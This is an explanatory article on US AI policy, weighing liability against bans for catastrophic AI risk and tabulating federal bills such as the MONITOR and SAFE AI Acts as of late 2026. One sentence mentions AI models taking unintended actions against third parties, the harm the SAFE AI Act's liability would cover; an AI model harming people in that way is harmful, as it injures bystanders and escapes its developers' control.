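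If a court could make an AI company pay for all the harm it causes, a ban would add nothing. Suppose frontier development is worth $50 billion to a company and its customers and is expected to do $10 billion of harm. A company that had to pay for the harm would continue, and a ban would lose $40 billion in net benefit. If the expected harm were $80 billion, the same liability would lead the company to stop without a ban.

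The calculation changes if the harm is a 1 per cent chance of an $8 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is still $80 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so it expects to pay $10 billion and continues. A ban would stop it, but would also stop all the useful work, even if the true chance were one in 10,000 and the expected harm only $0.8 billion. Judges have no special skill in deciding which probability is right.

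The plaintiffs also face legal obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this California law have had to show that they lost money or property, though an organisation may be able to count money it diverted, as LASST says it did. The companies can argue that a warning about a future danger does not make today's research unfair. If such warnings help the plaintiffs win, executives may stop giving them. An order would also bind only the companies in the suit, so other developers, including Chinese ones, could continue.

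A licence falls between a price and a ban, because it forbids only the models that fail a test. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the commerce secretary block dangerous releases, and let CAISI require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. It would combine these rules with liability by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

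### Where the federal proposals stand

None of these bills is law. The liability bills from Durbin, Hawley, Murphy and Trahan have not passed either. In early December 2026 the other proposals stood as follows:

| Proposal | What it would do | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Shield developers from claims over errors in professional work | Overrides the claims it covers | Introduced June 2025, not law |
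| Great American AI Act | Require audits and incident reports, with fines of up to $1m a day | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones | Not law, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version |
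| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release | Keeps stronger ones | Newly introduced by Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Set binding standards, test models inside companies, extend liability | Keeps stronger ones | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| White House accord | Outside audits, internal controls and board oversight | No effect | Signed, not binding |

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

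All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Democrats, who won the midterm elections, will decide which to take up again. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.
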